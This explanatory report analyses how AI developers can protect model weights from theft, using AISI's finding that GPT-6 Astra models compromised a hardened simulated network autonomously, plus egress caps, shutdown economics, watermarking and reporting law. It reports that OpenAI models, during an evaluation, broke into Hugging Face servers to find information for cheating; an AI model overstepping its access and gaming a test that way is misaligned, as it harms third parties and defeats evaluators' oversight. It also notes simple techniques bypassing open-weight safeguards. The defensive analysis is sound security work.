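The question of how fast an intruder can move has become more pressing since December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted no weak route into it, and no human helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

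*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing and building the network.

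The conditions favored the models in several ways:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, that could respond to an attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards them as having in effect started from an existing foothold.
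- One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users.

The models also needed only to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, not to copy a large file out of it. The test therefore doesn't show that they could steal weights or avoid detection. AISI has said of its ranges in general that they don't penalize a model for setting off alerts. The models experimented a lot during the runs, which someone watching might have noticed. However, Thesis9 quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide might improve them.

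The extra access at the start matters less to a developer that already assumes a breach, as NIST's doctrine does. The test shows what can happen after an intruder gets a foothold and nobody responds. GPT-6.2 Astra typically gained administrative control in less than a day. An attack of median length that started at 6 p.m. on Friday would be over by 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. A team that reviews its alerts on Monday would be too late, and so might one that relies on an on-call engineer to connect several minor alerts overnight.

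Mandiant's dwell times all date from 2025, before this jump in ability. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with more speed, scale and persistence, though they exploited familiar weaknesses. Defenders would be unwise to count on an intruder needing weeks to find the weights.

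An egress limit is more valuable in this situation, because a more capable intruder can't send data through it any faster. Suppose an AI agent takes 15.4 hours to gain control and then needs 80 hours to send the weights through a cap of 100 megabits per second. The transfer is 84% of the total time. If a later model needs only one hour to gain control, the defenders still have 81 hours to detect and stop the theft, unless the model finds a way around the cap.

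Containing an intruder quickly may be enough to save a file of several terabytes, but it is much less likely to save a secret that fits on a page. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them cheat. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already identified and contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says Hugging Face used its own AI to do so. But Lewis Silkin also says that the models had found a way to reach the secret information they wanted.

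### When to stop the service

Sometimes the defenders can't tell which machines an intruder controls, and the only reliable way to stop a possible theft is to take the whole service offline. Let p be the chance that a thief will complete a copy if the service keeps running but won't if it stops. Let L be the loss from a theft and C the cost of the outage. Stopping is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or in other words if

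p > C / L

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. If we assume for illustration that the theft of a model would cost the company $5 billion, stopping the service for a day pays when p, the probability of a theft, is above about 3.7%. That threshold is far below the near certainty that a manager who shares NIST's preference for continuity might want before stopping the service.

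Shorter and smaller stops have lower thresholds. The table gives them for the same $5 billion loss and for one ten times as large.

| What stops | Outage cost | Threshold at a $5 billion loss | Threshold at a $50 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole service, one day | $185 million | 3.7% | 0.37% |
| Whole service, six hours | $46 million | 0.92% | 0.092% |
| One-twentieth of the service, one day | $9.2 million | 0.18% | 0.018% |

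Lost revenue is only a rough measure of an outage's cost, because subscribers may keep paying through a short outage and some customers may leave for good. The value of p depends on whether the shutdown would stop the theft. Even when a theft is certain, p is low if the thief probably has a complete copy already or could continue through a connection that the shutdown doesn't affect.

The quality of the alarm largely determines whether p reaches the threshold. Suppose that a theft the developer could still stop is under way on one day in 10,000, and that monitoring detects 90% of these thefts and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. About 8% of alarms would then be real, which is high enough to justify stopping the service for a day after each one. The developer would do this about once every two and a half years, and about 11 in 12 of these stops would be for false alarms. If false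 alarms came on one day in 100, only 0.9% of alarms would be real. That would still justify isolating a twentieth of the service, if the alarm showed which part was at risk, but not stopping all of it for a day.

After an alarm, it is safer for defenders to cut the outgoing connections first and investigate while they are down. A slow theft does often leave time to gather better evidence. If a cap on the transfer rate stretches the copying to 80 hours, the thief gets at most about one-eightieth of the file during an hour of investigation. But defenders rarely know when the copying began, and if the alarm came in the 79th hour, that extra hour could let the thief finish.

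The $5 billion covers only the company's own loss. A thief could also use the model to attack other companies or help people build weapons, and the victims would bear most of that harm. If that harm came to $45 billion, the total loss would be $50 billion and the threshold for a one-day stop would fall to 0.37%. At a 1% chance of theft, the company would save money by staying online, since its own expected loss is $50 million, but it ought to stop because the expected loss to everyone is $500 million.

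A company may ignore the difference even if its managers mean well. The outage is certain and visible to customers and investors the same day, while the harm to outsiders is uncertain and may come years later. The victims may never be able to trace that harm to the stolen model or make the company pay for it. If the service stays up and nothing happens, nobody will know how large the risk was.

Outages also hurt outsiders, which raises the threshold again. A hospital or bank that depends on the model could lose much more in a day than it pays for the service. If customers lost two dollars for every dollar of revenue the developer lost, a one-day outage would cost about $554 million in total. Dividing that by the $50 billion loss gives a threshold of 1.1%, still less than a third of the 3.7% the developer would use if it counted only its own losses.

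## Responding after the weights are gone

The company in the earlier example lost its weights in April and found out in June, when a shutdown could no longer help. The table lists the six things it still has to do, in the order they should start, though most will overlap.

| Step | What it restores | What it only limits |
|---|---|---|
| Establish whether a complete, usable copy left | Nothing | Wasted effort and false reassurance |
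| Evict the intruder | The owner's control of its own machines | Further theft |
| Replace credentials and keys | The secrecy of whatever they still protect | Further break-ins |
| Tell the government and others at risk | Nothing | Harm to people who can still protect themselves |
| Protect the next model | Nothing | The chance of a second theft |
| Prepare for misuse of the stolen model | Nothing | Harm done with the copy |

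### Finding out what left

Investigators can calculate the most that an intruder could have taken by multiplying the egress limit by the time the intruder had access. If an intruder had access for 30 hours and egress was capped at 100 megabits per second, the intruder could have taken at most 1.35 terabytes, or 37.5% of the 3.6-terabyte example model.

A thief could still have compressed the model before sending it out. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model fourteenfold. At that ratio, the example model would be 257 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in under six hours. Investigators should therefore also look for signs of compression on the servers, though a careful thief can make these signs hard to spot by compressing and sending the weights a piece at a time.

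If the stolen file is an encrypted backup, the key service's logs matter more than the network records because they may show whether the thief also got the key.

First estimates of a theft can be far too low, as OPM found when its count of stolen fingerprints rose fivefold. Unless the evidence rules out a usable copy, a developer should assume the thieves have one. If that assumption is wrong, the developer has wasted some preparation, which is less harmful than leaving other people exposed to a stolen model without warning.

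### Evicting the intruder and replacing the keys

The company should preserve its logs and the memory of the affected machines before it cleans them, because cleaning destroys evidence of what the intruder took. It should then close all the intruder's known routes at once. An intruder who sees one account disappear may use the others to take whatever remains.

Ross and colleagues suggest tracking how many rebuilt machines spend a period in a restricted part of the network, and how many get extra monitoring. A developer should use that period to confirm that the machines can be trusted before putting any weights on them.

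Defenders should replace passwords and keys after they evict the intruder, since an intruder who is still inside can steal the new ones too. They should start with the accounts that control other accounts, followed by the key service, the list of people who may approve an export, and suppliers' access. Re-encrypting backups under a new key protects only those the thief hasn't already copied.

### Who has to be told

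A government may be able to do things the owner can't, such as identifying the intruder, seizing a server abroad or warning likely victims. The owner should also tell any suppliers and cloud companies the intruder may have come through, and any other developers the same group may be targeting. Customers need to know if their data was on the affected machines.

Going public immediately alerts the thief that the owner knows about the theft. The owner can avoid most of this risk by reporting confidentially to the authorities, and can do so before the investigation is finished.

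California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the category for theft of weights applies only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The developer then has 15 days from discovery to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft could also qualify under a separate category for catastrophic harm, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out largely by itself and that causes more than $1 billion in damage.

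New York's RAISE Act will have the same condition when its amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The earlier text from the New York State Senate covered the theft of weights even without any injury, if the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The amendments dropped this when they aligned the act with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) attributes the change to Governor Kathy Hochul's concern that the original was too broad and not specific enough.

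If a state steals a model and uses it quietly, neither law requires the developer to report the theft until someone is hurt, by which time a warning is too late to do much good.

The European Union comes closer to covering theft itself. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the exfiltration of weights among serious cybersecurity breaches and requires signatories to make a first report within five days. In the US, a 2023 securities rule on material cybersecurity incidents may also require listed companies to tell their investors about a theft.

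### Stolen files that "phone home"

Tainting, one of the approaches within NIST's Deception technique, can keep working after a theft. Ross and colleagues describe its purpose as to "make whatever adversaries steal also identify those adversaries or even harm them", for example by having stolen data "phone home".

A document can reveal where it was opened because the program that opens it follows instructions inside it. Suppose a developer plants a file called "deployment guide" that links to a tiny image on the developer's server. When the thief opens the file, the word processor fetches the image, and the server records the address of the thief's machine. This fails if the thief opens the file offline, and even a careless thief may reveal only the address of a rented server.

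Weights contain no such instructions. They are only numbers, and nothing in the arithmetic that turns them into an answer opens a network connection.

There are two partial exceptions. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, so an owner could hide a beacon there, but the thief can extract the weights and discard the rest. An owner could also train a model to secretly report back whenever it has internet access and seems to have been stolen. That would give customers a product with a hidden and possibly unreliable behavior, and a thief could defeat it by keeping the model offline. Tainted documents stored near the weights look like a better use of the idea.

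A company should be wary of trying to harm the thief. Breaking into or damaging someone else's computer is a crime in many countries, even in response to a theft, and the computer may belong to another victim.

### A watermark in the weights

The other form of tainting is a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the owner identify a particular copy later. Brown and colleagues tested one that holds a 128-bit message, enough to record when and where the copy was made, down to the server. It works like this:

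1. The owner adds spare bits to the message, so that it can still be read if some of the bits come out wrong.
2. A secret pattern picks out weights in one layer of the model and moves each of them slightly up or down.
3. To read the mark, the owner adds up the same weights, using the pattern to decide which to count as positive and which as negative. The small changes then reinforce one another, while the ordinary differences between weights mostly cancel out.

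Each weight the pattern uses changes by 6σ/√R, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and R is the number of weights in the pattern. With a million weights, each would change by only 0.6% of σ. The changes add up to 6σ√R, while the ordinary variation adds up to about σ√R, so the signal is roughly six times as strong as the noise.

Computing the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, once the weights and data were loaded. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might to adapt it. After that, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the spare bits were enough to recover the whole message.

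This result is promising, but the test was mild. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The fine-tuning in the test also used less than 1/800 of the billion tokens they used to repair their compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. A thief who has to get past an egress limit is likely to compress and repair the weights, and the reported watermark test doesn't include either step.

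Because the mark is so easy to add, a developer could give every server a different one each time it loads the model. This would complicate some other defenses. An integrity check that compares the weights with a recorded fingerprint has to run before the weights are marked, or it will report a change. A server that recomputes answers to look for hidden data may need the same mark as the server it is checking, since even slightly different weights can occasionally change a word in the answer. A thief who gets two copies with different marks can also compare them to see which weights differ.

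### If the thief keeps the model secret

A watermark identifies which copy was stolen, but not who stole it. If the mark traces the copy to a particular server on a particular night, investigators know which logs to read and which route to close. The mark can also help the owner prove in court that a model is theirs. Employees who know that every copy is marked may be less willing to leak one.

The owner needs the weights to read the mark, because the model's answers aren't enough. A state that runs the stolen model in its own buildings may never give the owner a chance to examine it. The mark would then be useful only if the copy surfaced some other way, for example through a police raid, a defector or a second theft. Marking is still worth doing, since it takes only a tenth of a second per copy, but it doesn't stop a secretive thief from using the model.

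Ross and colleagues also suggest watching public sources for signs of disclosure. For weights, this means searching file-sharing sites and testing suspiciously capable new AI services with questions that the stolen model answers in unusual ways. This monitoring will find a thief who publishes or sells the model.

### Two losses that nobody could reverse

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops.

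Meta didn't need a watermark to discover that LLaMA's weights had leaked, because the leaked copy was public. If each approved researcher had received a differently marked copy, though, the mark might have shown whose copy it was. Meta could then have cut off that person's access to later models, but it couldn't have retrieved LLaMA. In July 2023, Meta released the weights of the successor, Llama 2, to the public.

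The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a more damaging loss. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the way they share files. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw a month earlier. The Washington Post later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft.

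The patch made EternalBlue useless against any computer that had installed the update, though it didn't make the tool secret again. Many computers were still unpatched in May 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya, the malware that hit Maersk in June, used it as well. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others on the network, so even patched computers weren't necessarily safe.

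The NSA's loss was easier to limit than it might have been because the stolen tool depended on a particular flaw that one company could fix everywhere.

### What could serve as a patch

A stolen model can help with many kinds of harm, so its usefulness to an attacker doesn't depend on one flaw. Each kind of harm needs its own defense, and some have no defense that anyone could put in place quickly.

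Defending against hacking offers the closest parallel to the EternalBlue patch, because the owner still has the same model as the thief. The owner can use it to find flaws in important software and report them to the maintainers, ideally before the thief finds them. Anthropic did something similar, without a theft, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

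Even after maintainers fix a flaw, users remain exposed until they install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A hurried effort to repair the world's software after a theft could therefore reveal new flaws to attackers before users are protected. Maintainers would need to keep fixes private until users can install them, which is hard for projects that develop their code in public.

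For biological weapons, the nearest things to a software patch are better screening of synthetic DNA orders, faster detection of outbreaks, and stocks of treatments. These take years to build and help whether or not anyone has stolen a model, so it makes sense to start before a theft. Fraud has partial remedies, such as calling back to confirm a request before making a large payment. If the thief mainly wants the model to speed up its own AI research, the rest of the world has no vulnerability to patch.

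The company in the example would start searching for software flaws in June, two months after the thief could have started. That timing is worse than it was for EternalBlue, when the fix was released before the tool became public.

### How quickly the loss fades

Some people would say that none of this matters for long, because AI models improve so quickly that anyone will soon be able to download one as good as the stolen one. LLaMA supports this view, since free models overtook it within a few months.

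The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a thief's advantage would last. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's similar estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, also measures the gap in hacking ability.

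| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
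| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two leading open-weight models | 4–7 months |

These gaps change from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had appeared in those 29 days. The gap may be shrinking over the longer term, at least for hacking, where AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

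If the pattern continues, a thief who takes the best public model today can expect to stay ahead of open-weight models for roughly three to seven months. An unreleased model would give the thief a longer lead. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model that achieves it. If a thief took a model three months before its release and an open-weight equal appeared three months after the release, the lead would last six months.

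For a company that worries only about competitors, this is a reasonable argument for spending less on protecting old models. The argument is weaker for the newest model, because a model may earn much of its revenue in the months before rivals match it.

### Why a few months can matter

Defenders and thieves can both do much in the months before everyone has an equal model. Fasano and colleagues wrote five months after Mythos Preview was announced, when GLM-5.3 had just made similar hacking abilities available to anyone. Defenders had used those five months to find and fix flaws. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in April, the thief could have searched the same software for flaws at the same time, and the restricted release would have given much less protection. AISI likewise describes this gap as preparation time for defenders.

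A state could also turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. It might use the model to break into networks and leave hidden access behind, or to improve its own next model. Neither gain disappears when an equally capable open-weight model is released.

A stolen model doesn't lose its capabilities over time, so one that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen in 2026 will be able to give the same help in 2030. The danger falls only if defenses improve, for example if laboratories screen DNA orders more carefully. A model that is a generation behind is less competitive, but an attacker who has a working recipe doesn't need the latest model.

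The theft largely stops making a difference once an equally dangerous model is free to download, which is a good reason for the owner to reduce its special precautions at that point. But the open-weight model has to match the stolen one in the dangerous ability, which may take longer than matching its average score. The late-2026 estimates put open-weight models about twice as far behind in hacking as in general ability. Their developers might also leave out some knowledge, such as how to make pathogens, in which case a stolen model could stay unusually dangerous for years.

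Safeguards on GLM-5.3, the open-weight model, make less difference. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time. AISI points out that anyone who has a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can't monitor or ban such users. This also applies to someone who has stolen the weights.

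Besides, if a theft no longer matters because everyone has the same ability, the harm the owner was trying to prevent can now come from anywhere.

### The hardware a thief needs

A thief needs more than a laptop to run a large model, but less than a data center. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Weights of that size take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, a common compression level for running models. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the thief would need at least 18 chips, which takes three standard eight-chip servers. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one eight-chip server is enough.

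Governments and large companies own many thousands of such chips, and a well-funded criminal group could rent a few servers. Those servers could run a small team of AI agents around the clock, though they couldn't serve millions of customers. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a hacking attempt using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the higher price, $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 attempts.

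A thief who compressed the weights heavily to get them out needs more hardware to repair the copy. Conventional training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for a model of this size, which would fill the memory of 560 H100s. If the billion tokens that Brown and colleagues used on their small model were enough, the repair would take those chips about a day. Some training methods use less memory, so 560 chips is closer to an upper estimate. An egress limit that forces thieves to compress heavily may still put a working copy out of reach for some criminal groups, though not for a state.

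Controls on the sale and rental of advanced chips can slow some thieves after the weights are stolen. But a copy on a disk doesn't deteriorate, so a thief without enough chips can keep it until chips become cheaper or the thief finds a buyer with a data center.

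## Judging whether a security plan protects the secret or only the service

Since an owner can do little once a model is stolen, it is worth checking beforehand whether a security plan would prevent the theft. The uptime and recovery figures that plans often include are little help with this.

### NIST's sample metrics

Ross and colleagues give sample metrics for each of the eight objectives, which organizations can use as a starting point for their own. The company that lost its weights in April without an interruption to its service could have done well on at least four of them.

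| Sample metric | Objective | Effect of the theft on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources backed up | Prepare | None, and adding readable backups raises the score while giving a thief more to steal |
| Time from first disruption until essential functions are available | Continue | None, because nothing stopped |
| Average time to recover from incidents | Understand | None, if the company rebuilt its servers quickly in June |
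| Share of restored data checked for integrity | Reconstitute | None, because copying doesn't change a file |

These are sensible metrics for a service. Three others do carry over to secrecy, but each can mislead.

The average time from the first warning to the isolation of a component is close to what a developer needs to know, but it excludes thefts that set off no alarm. A team could cut this average from 20 minutes to five while missing most thefts.

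The percentage of sensitive data that is encrypted has a different weakness as a measure, because it counts every copy equally. A developer that encrypts 199 of its 200 stored copies of the weights scores 99.5%, but a thief can still take the unencrypted copy. The score also doesn't count the readable weights in the memory of the machines that run the model.

The size of the attack surface matters too, and Ross and colleagues divide it into hardware, software, suppliers, users and privileged users. These parts have no common unit, so a single total can hide a bad change. For example, closing 50 ordinary accounts doesn't make up for adding one administrator who can read the weights.

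Another useful sample metric is the share of resources whose access controls stay in force throughout a recovery. Engineers rebuilding a system in a hurry may give themselves access to the weights and forget to remove it. But none of the sample metrics measures how much data can leave, and that largely determines whether a thief has time to take a copy.

### Six measures for a secret

The measures in this table are proposals and don't come from NIST. People can game each of them, sometimes without realizing it when they simplify a report.

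| Measure | How to measure it | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | Search storage and memory, including for late training checkpoints and compressed versions, and compare the result with the key service's log | Count a whole data center as one copy |
| People and services able to read them | List every account that can read the weights or give itself permission to | Put 40 people behind one shared account |
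| Maximum outflow per day | Add up the hardware limits on all exits, then try to exceed them | Report average traffic instead of the limit |
| Days to steal a compressed copy | Divide the smallest file a thief would want by the maximum outflow | Use the full size of the weights |
| Tested time to isolate | In unannounced drills, time from the first byte copied to the last connection cut | Start the clock at the alarm, or hold drills only in office hours |
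| Share of exits covered by the cap | Have an outside team trace every route out, including maintenance links and removable drives | Leave an awkward exit off the list |

The share of exits with a cap has to be 100%. Suppose a developer caps 99 of its 100 exits at 1 megabit per second each and leaves a 10-gigabit-per-second maintenance link uncapped. The share is 99%, but a thief can take the whole 3.6-terabyte example model through the uncapped link in 48 minutes.

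A developer should compare the time its slowest isolation drill took with the time the fastest possible theft would take. An average drill time can hide a very slow response, such as one on a night when the on-call engineer didn't answer.

It also helps to look at all six together, because a developer that merges two teams' clusters could halve its number of readable copies but double the number of people who can read each one.

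### Two plans for the same model

Suppose a developer needs 120 groups of chips to serve the example model to its customers, and each group holds a readable copy of the weights. The developer is choosing between two plans.

The three-region plan puts 60 groups in each region, so any two regions can carry the full load. If one fails, the other two take over in five minutes. Each region has a capped link for customers and an uncapped 10-gigabit link for maintenance and new models.

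The one-site plan puts all 120 groups in one guarded building and caps total outgoing data at 50 megabits per second. That rate is enough for 100 million users of a text service if the developer compresses the answers to a tenth of their size. An encrypted backup is stored elsewhere, but restoring the service from it would take 30 days because the developer would first have to find chips and secure a new building.

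Assume that each site has a 12-hour outage every two years and a 2% yearly chance of destruction, and that sites fail independently. Under either plan, the security team's slowest drill took three hours from the start of copying.

| | Three live regions | One controlled site |
|---|---|---|
| Expected downtime per year | 8 minutes, for a third of customers | 20 hours |
| Longest outage the plan allows for | 5 minutes | 30 days |
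| Readable copies | 180 | 120 |
| People and services able to read them | 150 | 12 |
| Maximum outflow per day | 325 terabytes | 0.54 terabytes |
| Time to steal a copy compressed fourteenfold | About a minute | 11.4 hours |
| Tested time to isolate | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Share of exits covered by the cap | 50% | 100% |

The three-region plan protects the service far better than the one-site plan, although a faulty software update could take down all its regions at once. It fails to protect the secret, because the thief would finish copying the weights almost three hours before the team cut the connection. Under the one-site plan, the team would cut the connection more than eight hours before the thief could finish. Even if the thief could shrink the weights to 1/32 of their size, copying them would take five hours.

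At the $185 million a day that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026, the one-site plan's 20 hours of downtime a year would cost about $157 million. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the plan must lower the yearly chance of theft by more than about 3.1 percentage points to pay for itself. If the loss to everyone is $50 billion, 0.31 points is enough. Nobody can measure the chance of theft that precisely, so the choice is a matter of judgment. The one-site plan also needs a third fewer chips, which offsets some of the cost.

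Research also slows down if the one-site plan requires a review of all code that runs near the weights. Suppose a researcher runs 20 one-day experiments in sequence, and the review adds half a day to each one that needs direct access to the weights. If a quarter of them need it, the series takes 22.5 days instead of 20. If all of them do, it takes 30 days. A developer whose researchers mostly study the model's internals would lose much more time than one whose researchers mostly need its outputs.

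Both plans can be improved without giving up their main advantage. The three-region developer could close its maintenance links and deliver new models on encrypted drives. Each region would then need a cap of 25 megabits per second, enough for half the customers, which makes 75 megabits per second across all three. Stealing the compressed copy would take 7.6 hours, so most of the plan's weakness came from the three fast maintenance links, not from having three regions. But a copy 1/32 the size would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is too close to the time the team took in its slowest drill, and the developer would still have three buildings to guard.

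The one-site developer could prepare a second guarded building that stores the weights only in encrypted form and is used for other work until it is needed. If the second building could take over in two days, expected downtime would fall from 20 hours a year to seven.

### Tests that produce evidence

A reviewer can learn more from three tests than from a plan's description of its safeguards. One test is to try to steal something. SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, already includes such testing in its control on exfiltration, and organizations that adopt the control choose how often to test.

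For this test, the developer makes a 3.6-terabyte file of random numbers and stores it beside the real weights under the same access rules. It shouldn't use the real weights, because a successful attack would put a copy on the testers' computer. The developer also makes a dummy encryption key and, because random numbers don't compress, a separate 257-gigabyte file to stand in for a compressed copy of the weights. A red team, which plays the attacker, starts with control of one serving machine and tries to get each item out. The developer should count what arrives at the red team's outside computer, since its monitoring may have missed the transfer.

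For the dummy key, the question is whether the key service would release it to the red team in the first place.

The second test is an isolation drill. Someone starts a harmless transfer at three in the morning on a holiday without telling the security team, and records when the last byte leaves. The team should actually cut the connections, at least for part of the service, because merely saying they would call the network engineer doesn't show that the engineer would answer. The drill's organizer should also record how long the service took to come back.

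A few successful drills are weaker evidence than they seem. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Thirty successes in thirty attempts lower that limit to 9.5%.

The third test is an inventory of copies. Before the search, someone hides 20 dummy copies around the company's storage. Suppose the searchers find 18 of the dummies and 45 real copies that weren't on the list. They found 90% of the dummies, so they probably found about 90% of the real copies too, with around five left to find. The true number may be higher, because a researcher's renamed and compressed copy can be harder to find than a dummy.

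Passing all three tests shows only that the testers didn't find a way out of the system, as it was then, in the time they had. A state might still succeed, since it could bribe an employee or tamper with a chip on its way from the factory, which red teams rarely do. No test can rule out an earlier theft. A pass against one attacker also may not hold against later ones. The AI Security Institute's simulated network, for example, withstood an older model but fell to newer ones.

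A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because finding a single route out disproves the claim that none exists.

### What the existing yardsticks measure

RAND's five security levels measure how well a developer keeps its weights secret, not how well it keeps its service running, and some of the requirements are easy to check. For example, from SL2 upward, weights may be stored on servers but not on laptops or other local devices. A developer with one forgotten copy on a researcher's laptop therefore falls short of SL2, even if it claims that level in its plan.

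*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The current version, 0.1, is a preliminary draft from March 2026, and its web edition was updated on June 4. It adds guidance for AI developers to 43 controls, nearly all of them from SP 800-53.

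The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 needs many other controls, so a developer could meet all 43 in the draft and still not reach SL5.

The NIST SP 800-53 control requires organizations to prevent exfiltration but leaves the method open, so a developer could rely on monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves each "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of machines with direct access to the weights, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. They haven't settled the rate, which depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker. A reviewer should therefore ask a developer that claims to follow their draft how many days a theft would take at its chosen rate.

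The draft mostly avoids the conflict between secrecy and service by leaving out the public service. Its main use case is a developer whose AI systems do research inside the company. It prohibits connections from the SL5 network to outside networks, so a company can't use that network to sell access to its best model over the internet.

Some conflict remains even inside the company. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across several sites may become infeasible. They also require two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between buildings. If each device works 99.9% of the time and blocks all traffic when it fails, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 with a single device. Thiergart and colleagues list how to provide backups for these devices as an open question.

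Appendix E of NIST's resiliency publication is a much poorer guide to secrecy, though its length might suggest otherwise. Ross and colleagues went through SP 800-53 and listed the controls that directly support cyber resiliency. They asked of each control:

1. Is it mainly about confidentiality, integrity or availability against threats other than advanced persistent threats? If so, it counts as conventional security.
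2. Is it mainly about keeping operations going through natural disasters, infrastructure failures or errors? If so, it counts as conventional continuity planning.
3. Does it match one of the 14 techniques, or one of the approaches within them?

They also generally left out policies, documentation and routine compliance checks, such as whether patches are up to date. Under these rules, a redundant secondary system counts as a resiliency control, so a plan can implement more of the listed controls by adding another live copy of the model.

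Of the 43 controls in the SL5 draft, 20 are on NIST's list, including the one on exfiltration. Six more would have to be included because SP 800-53 requires organizations to adopt a basic control whenever they adopt one of its enhancements. The other 17 include staff screening, an insider threat program, double-door entrances that stop people from slipping in behind an employee, and protected storage for encryption keys. A reviewer who receives a plan based on Appendix E could start by checking for those 17.

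NIST is also developing its own additions to SP 800-53 for AI. The project is now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and its scope includes model weights.

### Secrets too small for a cap

A plan can do well on all six measures and still not cover the knowledge of how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect such techniques and design knowledge, and points out that they have no natural "size defense". A one-page description of a training method, at 24,000 bits, passes through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in about a fortieth of a second. Someone can also carry the method out in their head, and experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

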